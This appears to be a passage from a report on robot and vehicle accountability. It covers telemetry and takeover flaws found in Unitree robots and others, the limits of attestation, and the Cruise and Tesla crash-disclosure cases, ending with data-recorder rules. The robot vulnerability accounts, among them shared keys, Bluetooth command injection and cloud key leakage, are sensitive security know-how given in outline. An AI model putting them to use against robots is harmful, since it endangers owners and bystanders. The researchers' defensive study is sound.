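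This works well when the user is the person harmed and wants to complain. Someone who used a model to plan a crime would have no reason to reveal the conversation, and a pedestrian hit by a robot would have no copy of its camera images. The operator of a delivery robot could log every tool call in full, since a command to open the lid reveals little about passers-by. The robot could encrypt the images with a key held by an independent party, who would release it only after an accident or a complaint. This would prevent the operator from browsing the images, but also from seeing early signs that the network was failing to detect pedestrians.

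## Inspections of robots on sale

Owners need to know what a robot already sends, and to whom, before they can decide what it should report. Manufacturers do not always tell them, so several researchers have taken commercial robots apart to find out.

### Inside the Unitree G1

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, examined the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. He opened its chest and identified the chips on the main board. He then copied the robot's files, figured out how its central programs worked, and recorded the connections it made to outside servers while running. He did not publish how he first gained access to the robot's system.

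He thinks the G1's security architecture is probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far. The robot encrypts its configuration files in two layers and sets new passwords each time it starts. One program supervises the others, restarts any that stop, and blocks attempts to attach a debugger to it.

The outer layer of encryption uses the same key in every G1, and Mayoral-Vilches recovered that key in less than 0.02 seconds. The inner layer depends on each robot's own identifiers, and more than 500 attempts to reverse it failed. A table in his report lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, which contradicts his finding about the shared key.

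The robot also stored the private key for its connection to Unitree's servers in a file that every program could read. A malicious program with ordinary privileges could copy the key and try to send false telemetry under the robot's identity. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) say in *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the G1, that they prepared a login with the recovered credentials but did not send it for ethical reasons, so nobody has shown that the servers would have accepted it.

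### What the G1 transmitted

Within five seconds of starting, two of the robot's programs opened encrypted connections to servers that Mayoral-Vilches says are in China. He read the messages by intercepting them on the robot just before encryption. In a ten-minute session on 9 September 2025, he captured status reports of about 4.5 kilobytes each, which the robot was set to send every 300 seconds.

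The G1 also collects sound, images and maps, and the two accounts differ on whether this data leaves the robot. The longer account calls the G1 an espionage platform. In the shorter one, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that their capture did not confirm any upload of such data.

| Data | What the researchers observed | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, tilt and heading, joint positions and temperatures, running programs, memory use | The robot sent them to outside servers | – |
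| Sound | A voice program recorded continuously and passed the sound to other programs on the robot | The robot could send it out |
| Video | The robot had a live camera stream and a software library for sending video to Amazon's cloud | The robot could send it out |
| Laser scans, 3D maps, satellite position | Programs on the robot exchanged them | The robot could send them out |

The published data rates need correcting. Mayoral-Vilches reports about 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, but also a total of 187,378 bytes in ten minutes. That total averages about 2,500 bits per second (187,378 × 8 / 600), which is about 400 times lower. The higher figure may be the speed of short bursts.

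At 2,500 bits per second, the connection could not have carried continuous video or even the audio of an ordinary mobile call. But the total of 187,378 bytes does not include data from the robot's chat program, which had a separate connection to another server. Two or three status reports would make up less than a tenth of that total, so the robot must have sent the main server something else or reported more often than its setting implied.

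Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy notice, no request for consent, no way to opt out, and no light or sound to show that the robot was recording. He concludes that this breaks European privacy law, which is his own reading and not a regulator's decision. He founded Alias Robotics, which develops the AI hacking tool his report recommends as a defence, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The messages he captured are still good evidence, but his claims about espionage go well beyond what they show.

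An owner can block the G1's connections with a firewall, but that would not work for the Hookii Neomow, a robot mower with its own mobile data connection. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, reports that the mower sent its GPS position every 30 seconds and operating data every five. Every mower in the fleet held the same login details. Using these and a default password on the server, the inspectors could see 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

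### Takeovers by Bluetooth

Owners set up a Unitree robot by sending it the name and password of a Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes how Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre used this step to take control of the robots. The robots shared fixed encryption keys, and anyone who had the keys could pass as an authorised user. A robot would then run commands hidden in the network name or password, with full control of the operating system. An infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them.

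NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) attributes the flaw to firmware that several models share. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a separate inspection of Unitree's Go2 robot dog, also found that the phone app contains a fixed key, which is the same for every Go2.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. By their account, the company stopped answering in July, and they published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them soon. The part of the announcement that IEEE Spectrum quotes mentions "network-related issues" but not telemetry.

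In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the G1. This time an attacker needed the target robot's own key. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with an account, without checking that they owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could send the robot's Bluetooth program more data than it had reserved memory for and make it run a command.

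The other flaw required access to the robot's network. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, explains in *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) that an attacker could place a file in a folder from which a trusted service ran scripts. Paganini (2026) notes in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot on only two machines in one room. Unitree responded much better than in 2025, fixing the cloud service before publication and paying Laflamme a bounty.

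INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that outsiders can obtain the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates, so a robot might trust an altered update. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a critical flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the Go2.

| Made public | Affected robots | Fixes and known use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Wi-Fi setup | Go2, B2, G1 and H1, and also R1 according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Unitree announced fixes on 29 September 2025 |
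| February 2026, firmware updates | Apparently all Unitree models then on sale | Nobody had published a way to install altered firmware |
| August 2026, both G1 flaws | G1 EDU up to version 1.5.2 | Cloud service corrected in July; version 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack |
| October 2026, command flaw | Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 | No known attacks on the day of publication |

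VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* confirms which versions have the August Bluetooth flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, and reports that Laflamme has not checked the fix himself.

Other makers have similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the digital certificates in Shark vacuum cleaners could also be used to command other people's vacuums until the company corrected its cloud service in July 2026. Anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces, could steer it without logging in, and the Spanish advisory lists no fix. A new public database of robot flaws has confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 entries, though some of the others may have been repaired without an announcement.

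### Would attestation have revealed the attacks?

None of these researchers tested attestation against the flaws, so the answers here are inferred from how each attack works, assuming that the robot's measured boot is sound and its owner has the right reference values. Run-time attestation here includes logging files as the kernel loads them and recording the path a program takes.

| Attack | Boot-time attestation | Run-time attestation |
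|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in Wi-Fi details | Only if the intruder alters files that the robot measures at its next start | Only if the command loads an unapproved program or script |
| Script placed in a trusted folder | Only if the robot loads the script again at its next start | Yes, if the policy covers scripts |
| Overfilled memory in the Bluetooth program | No | Probably, if it records that program's path |
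| Altered firmware update | Yes, after the restart | Adds little |
| Key obtained from the cloud service | No | No |
| Commands sent with another robot's credentials, or without a login | No | No |
| Telemetry that the manufacturer built in | No | No |

The Wi-Fi attack is hard to detect because the robot's own approved script runs the command. If the command only restarts the robot, every file involved is on the approved list. Makris warns that a more ambitious intruder could add a program to the start-up routine, send data out and block new firmware. Measured boot would reveal the added program at the next restart if the policy covered the start-up files. File logging could reveal it sooner.

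File logging would miss the planted script if it recorded only the interpreter, a gap Nicholas Wang described. The memory attack can work without changing any file, but it makes the Bluetooth program call a function from a place where it normally never would, and control-flow attestation looks for such calls.

In the last three rows, the robot runs approved software that does what its makers programmed it to do. A valid attestation quote from a G1 would show only that the telemetry program was intact. The owner instead needs a firewall log, a proper login check or a robot from a different manufacturer.

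The United States restricts robots based on where they were made, rather than on what inspections find. On 28 July, the FCC, the US communications regulator, added foreign-made humanoids, robot dogs and other mobile robots to its list of equipment that threatens national security (FCC, 2026). Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that listed equipment cannot receive new authorisation, and that the government's reasons included hacking and supply-chain risks. Attestation could hardly replace this rule, because a suspect manufacturer would also supply the keys and reference values that attestation relies on.

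### Which robots offer attestation to their owners

There is little public evidence on whether robots on sale offer remote attestation. Security inspectors look mainly for ways to break in, and a manufacturer could offer attestation to business customers without advertising it.

Mayoral-Vilches reports that the G1's board lacks hardware security modules, which suggests that it has no separate TPM. Its main processor supports a TEE, which Unitree could use to build attestation. The secure boot weaknesses he lists come from research on that processor family, so they do not establish how the G1 itself boots.

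*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compares six four-legged robots and describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as the usual benchmark for security. It found no published independent audit of another of the robots, and no public details of that robot's encryption, authentication or key management. This doesn't establish whether a given robot offers its owner attestation.

A buyer therefore has to ask the manufacturer what attestation the robot supports. Useful attestation would let the owner send their own nonce and receive a signed quote with its logs. The owner would also need the hashes of each software release and a certificate for the signing key. If a data sheet mentions only secure boot, the buyer can't assume that any of these are available.

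An open-source alternative such as Keylime is not easy to install, because its agent needs administrator rights that the manufacturer may withhold. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

### Whom attestation serves

Attestation could also leave an owner worse off. Suppose the owner of a G1 gained administrator rights and removed the telemetry program. If the robot had to attest to Unitree's servers, Unitree could detect the change and refuse the robot updates or cloud functions until the owner restored the program.

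Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, made this kind of objection in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* He called trusted computing "treacherous computing" because it relies on keys that the owner cannot read and lets companies decide which programs may open a file or use a service. He later judged the TPMs in PCs harmless because they had failed to give companies this control in practice. He withdrew that judgment in 2022 because the newer TPM 2.0 supports remote attestation.

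In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a remedy called owner override. It would let a machine's owner, when physically present, make the chip sign any measurements they chose. Companies could not refuse service to modified machines because they could not identify them. But the owner of an apartment building would also lose the protection of attestation, since a delivery company could run software without a speed limit and attest to the approved version.

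The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone besides a machine's owner has a legitimate claim to evidence that the owner cannot falsify. Stallman's case is strong for a laptop that plays films, because it affects few people besides its owner. A G1 weighs about 40 kilograms and may work among strangers, who have good reason to want evidence that its owner has not switched off collision detection. They have no comparable interest in whether it sends telemetry to Unitree, so a fair policy would require measurement of the safety software and leave the telemetry program to the owner.

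Defenders of attestation reply that the owner could run the verifier and set its policy, since RFC 9334 treats manufacturer and verifier as separate roles. This would help the owner detect an intruder, but it would not stop Unitree from demanding evidence as well. Whoever controls the robot's operating system decides which requests reach the TPM, so the owner has little control over who can verify the robot without administrator rights or a contract that guarantees that control.

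Manufacturers can also publish their software and its measurements, as Apple does for its AI servers. If the G1's manufacturer had done this, outsiders could have found the telemetry program without dismantling a robot, and owners could have checked that their robots ran the published version. Publication makes a function harder to hide, but if an owner removes the function, the robot still fails attestation.

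### Proving that a robot is genuine without identifying it

Critics also object that attestation makes machines traceable. If a robot signs every quote with the same key, the operators of the buildings it visits can compare records and reconstruct its route. In early designs, a trusted company issued temporary keys to each chip, but that company could tell the operators which chip had each key.

In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a solution called direct anonymous attestation, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted for the TPM. In simplified form, it works as follows.

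1. The robot's TPM chooses a secret number *f*.
2. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks once that the TPM is genuine and signs *f* without seeing it.
3. At a door, the TPM proves that it has an issuer's signature on a secret number, without revealing the number or the signature. The proof includes the door's nonce.
4. The TPM also sends a pseudonym, *N* = *gᶠ* mod *p*, and proves that it used the same *f*. Here *p* is a public prime number, and *g* is a number derived from the building's name.

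As a toy example, let *p* be 23.

| | Building A (*g* = 2) | Building B (*g* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with *f* = 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Robot with *f* = 4 | 16 | 12 |

Building A recognises the first robot whenever it returns, because the pseudonym is always 13. But with numbers of realistic size, neither the two buildings nor the issuer that once checked the robot's chip can work out that 13 and 2 belong to the same robot. If the robot uses a new random *g* for each visit, even a single building cannot recognise it when it returns.

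This privacy makes stolen keys harder to deal with. If somebody finds the value 7 on the internet, Building A can calculate 2⁷ mod 23 = 13 and reject that pseudonym. If the thief keeps the number secret, Building A can ban the pseudonym 13 after an incident, but Building B cannot tell which of its own pseudonyms to ban. If the operator had a list of identified robots, it could withdraw robot 17 everywhere at once.

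The operator could act as the issuer and sign secrets only for its own robots, so that doors could recognise its fleet. Each proof would identify the company but not the robot, though a camera at the door could still read a number painted on the robot's side.

Direct anonymous attestation also does not answer Stallman's main objection, because a service can refuse modified software without knowing whose it is. It hides nothing from a manufacturer that receives the robot's GPS position every 30 seconds.

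## Accident investigations and data-recorder rules

A machine's telemetry matters most after an accident, when the company that holds it may be at fault and have a reason to disclose only part of it. The best-documented disputes over such disclosure involve automated cars.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

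Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and Cruise filed the firm's report with one of those regulators (Cruise, 2024). The engineering firm Exponent examined the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a timeline. Times here are measured from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

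| Time | Event | What the taxi's systems made of it |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The pedestrian and the other car are on course to collide | The software predicted both paths but did not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 s | The other car hits her | A camera captured the impact |
| −0.3 s | She is just in front of the taxi | The software identified her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h | The software wrongly registered a side impact |
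| 1.8 s | The taxi stops and almost immediately moves off again | A side camera showed her feet and lower legs, but the software did not identify them |
| 3.8 s | Her body resists the taxi's movement | A front wheel spun at roughly 32 km/h, although the taxi never exceeded 12 km/h while dragging her |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good | The software had reacted to the wheel slip without identifying its cause |

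The cameras recorded much of what happened, but the software misinterpreted it. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so attestation would presumably have found nothing wrong either. If the taxi had transmitted only its software's conclusions, the recipient would have read about a side impact followed by a routine move to the kerb. The taxi stopped early because its wheel speed did not match its actual movement, which is the kind of mismatch that physics-based checks look for. It might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

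### What Cruise told whom

Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. One later recalled seeing and hearing "the bumps". Cruise's response team still classified the accident as minor at first.

Three minutes after the crash, the taxi sent the contractors a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. In exchange for a copy of this clip, the police let Cruise take the taxi back to its premises instead of impounding it. Cruise then had sole custody of the complete record. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but employees were not notified until 6:28. An engineer had already worked out from the remote assistance data that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian beneath it, and told colleagues at 3:45.

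More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with regulators that day. What outsiders learned, and when, varied a great deal.

| Recipient | First account | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | The police received the 14-second clip on the night | All three saw the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging |
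| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety | A video call on 3 October in which playback failed | The full video that afternoon, but no written description of the dragging until 3 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the taxis | A video call on 3 October, whose content is in dispute | The full video on 13 October |
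| Reporters | A clip that ended around the moment of impact, and a statement that the taxi had stopped immediately afterwards | A public statement by Cruise on 24 October |

Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to explain the dragging only if asked. During the call with NHTSA, the connection kept failing. According to at least two participants, the presenter paused the video after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. Cruise sent NHTSA the file at 1:40 that afternoon. Less than an hour later, it filed a mandatory written report that left out the dragging, although the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". In a second report about a week later, Cruise said there was nothing to update.

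The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full video, though with interruptions. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not determine which account was correct. Cruise therefore had no reliable record of what it had shown the regulator, although it had a detailed record of what its taxi did. When the DMV asked for a longer video from all nine cameras, Cruise first showed one from six, which omitted the low front views that showed the dragging most clearly.

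The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and report regularly on its operations for two years. In November 2024 it also accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Under the terms announced by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise had to pay $500,000, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the agreement within three years.

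That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove what each employee intended. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators, and could not interview several contractors. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

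### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Florida case, the dispute was over whether the data existed at all. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that on 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 100 km/h while bending down to look for his phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

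The car had recorded data and video from the seconds before the crash. According to evidence at the trial, it sent them to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs did not receive this material at first, and Tesla denied having it. A forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered evidence of it from the car's computer. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing key evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

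The recovery was partly luck, because a deleted file's contents usually stay in storage only until the computer writes over them. If that had happened, the plaintiffs might never have been able to contradict Tesla.

In August 2025 a federal jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and observers expected Tesla to appeal.

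Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions the alleged deletion when discussing the punitive damages, and the allegation may well have influenced the jury. But the verdict concerned how Tesla designed and marketed Autopilot, so it doesn't establish whether Tesla hid the data or overlooked them.

### False, missing and withheld data

Both cases involved several kinds of failure, and each calls for a different remedy.

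| | Cruise | Benavides | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | The software's "side impact", and the statement that the taxi stopped immediately | Tesla's denial that it had the data | Evidence from an independent source |
| Missing | Laser-scanner readings of the area close to and under the taxi, which its own body blocked | The car's own copy, after the deletion | A list of what the machine should have recorded |
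| Withheld | The dragging, in two written reports and in the clips for reporters | The data on Tesla's servers, if the company knew about them | A copy outside the company's control, or a legal power to demand one |

A Cruise engineer warned colleagues that anyone could deduce the dragging by comparing the taxi's position before the impact with a bystander's video of where it finally stopped.

Digital signatures would have helped little in either case. If the taxi's cameras had signed every image, Cruise's 14-second clip would have passed verification, because nobody had altered its images. The signatures would not have revealed that the recording continued past the end of the clip.

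A tamper-evident log with regular deposits to an outside party would have been more useful. If the taxi had deposited its log's entry count and latest hash when it finally stopped, the DMV could have seen that the clip covered only part of the log and asked for the rest. In the Florida case, a deposit made at the time of the upload could have proved that a crash file existed, so Tesla could not plausibly have denied it. The plaintiffs would still have needed a court to make Tesla hand over the video.

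### Crash reports and crash rates

Cruise's written reports were due under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version, the third amendment, took effect on 16 June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says it significantly eases some reporting duties. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes instead of one. According to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025), the amendment also exempts crashes that cause little damage, with a limit of $1,000.

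The order covers crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, companies have to report only more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian. Reports give the time and place, the vehicles, the road conditions, any injuries and a written description. The order doesn't require companies to submit the vehicle's raw data with each report.

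Comparing companies by counting these reports may lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two companies are subject to the same reporting threshold, but company A runs taxis that transmit data constantly, while company B sells cars that signal a crash only when an airbag inflates. Company A may file more reports because it learns of more of its crashes.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 2 million |
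| Actual crashes | 100 | 40 |
| Crashes serious enough to report | 60 | 24 |
| Crashes the company learns about and reports | 57 | 12 |
| Reports per million miles | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 10 | 20 |

Company B's cars crash twice as often per mile as company A's, but its weaker telemetry misses half of its reportable crashes, so the two companies' reported crash rates per mile are about equal. Company A files almost five times as many reports, which makes it look more dangerous when the reports aren't adjusted for miles driven.

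The order doesn't collect the mileage needed for even the first correction. NHTSA obtained Cruise's mileage only through a separate consent order, which required the company to report the distance driven in each postal area, with and without a safety driver. The breakdown by area matters because a car encounters more pedestrians per mile in a crowded city centre than on a motorway.

The thresholds also prevent some comparisons. The data includes a crash that leaves a $1,500 dent in a driverless taxi, but usually not one that does the same damage to a car on Autopilot. A fall in reports of driverless crashes after June 2025 could be due only to the new damage limit. NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash.

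Even accurate counts and distances give only a rough estimate of how often a rare event happens. The October accident was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At 95% confidence, one injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between one in about 200 million miles and one in about 900,000 miles. Cruise's chief executive called the accident an extremely rare event and decided against grounding the fleet, citing its overall record, but that record was too short to show how rare such accidents were.

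### What the rules require of the record

The US order governs what companies report after a crash. UN and EU rules also govern what the machine itself has to record.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer a car within its lane, mainly on motorways, without the driver's constant attention. The car must record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a serious fault. Each entry has a time stamp and identifies the software version. The recorder does not have to store images. If the Cruise taxi had carried only such a recorder, an investigator might have learned that the taxi detected a collision and then started to pull over, but not that a person was underneath.

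UNECE, the UN body that hosts the negotiations, later adopted a broader rule for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rule, listed as UN Regulation 185 in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle rules, requires a data recorder and continuous monitoring of how vehicles perform after sale. UN News (2026) reports that the recorded data must be "available for oversight". Governments have six months after formal notification to object to a new UN vehicle regulation, so this one could not yet have been in force in early December 2026.

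During the drafting, GlobalAutoRegs recorded a proposal to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. If the trigger had been the taxi's impact with the pedestrian, such a recording would have shown most of the dragging but not the final stop at 8.8 seconds. Cruise's first clip was also 14 seconds long but ended before the taxi moved off again, so when a recording starts and ends can matter as much as its length.

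Longer recordings cost more and capture more passers-by. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from the European association of car-parts suppliers, objects that excessive data retention would needlessly raise storage costs. This is a reasonable argument against keeping all of a vehicle's video for months, but a much weaker one against keeping another minute after a collision.

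The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace malfunctions and monitor the system in use. Providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives separate new dates for stand-alone systems and for AI built into products.

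The Act's logging duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, and they may not apply directly to robots either. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case under the amendment, so a maker of delivery robots would need to check which law governs its logs.

The EU Machinery Regulation comes closest to attestation. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. For machines with a degree of autonomy, the manufacturer must enable a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Data about the safety system's decisions must remain available for one year.

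None of this requires a signed measurement. A robot could comply by displaying a version number, but malware that controlled the display could show the approved number. A manufacturer could instead meet the requirement with measured boot, which would give the owner much better evidence.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Protection from tampering | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
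| UN Regulation 157 | In force since January 2021 | Required, including against erasure | Through a standard interface, but national law decides who may read the data |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, not yet in force | Manufacturers must address manipulation of event logs under a separate cybersecurity rule, Regulation 155 | For oversight bodies |
| EU AI Act, logging | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products | A general cybersecurity duty, with no specific requirement for tamper-evident logs | For authorities, on a reasoned request |
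| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Required for safety-critical software and data | Software identity is easily accessible, but the logs are for national authorities on a reasoned request |

These protections are aimed mainly at someone who tampers with the machine. None of the four rules requires the manufacturer to deposit hashes with an outside party, so a manufacturer that controls the only copy of the data could still replace it. Access to the data is also limited, and none of the rules gives an injured pedestrian a general right to it. In May 2026, the UN working group on recorders was still planning guidance on access and on what "readily accessible" data means, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

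Another EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, may help more. It is due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026 onward, and it lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A company in Tesla's position that failed to produce a crash file would risk losing on the question of defect, but the claimant would first have to know enough to request the file.

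### An ethical black box for robots

Small robots that work among people generally have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed one, called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that it would record the robot's internal states as well as its sensor readings and movements. If a robot had a component that checked planned actions against ethical rules, an investigator could trace how that component evaluated them in the moments before an accident.

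Video shows that the Cruise taxi moved off after the collision. This kind of internal record would have included the taxi's classification of the collision as a side impact, which helps explain why it moved.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard. The recorder can be a separate device or a software module and is meant to store the data securely.

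The researchers have tried the recorder in a series of staged accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident involving a person wearing a powered upper-body frame. Other volunteers played the investigators. They interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, and compared the testimony with the recorder's data to decide what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

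Staged accidents can show whether investigators understand the data and whether the recorder stores what they need. They show less about what happens when the data would embarrass whoever holds it, because nobody in a staged accident faces a fine or a lawsuit. After a real accident with a delivery robot, the investigator might first have to get the recorder from an operator that has already taken the robot back to its depot.
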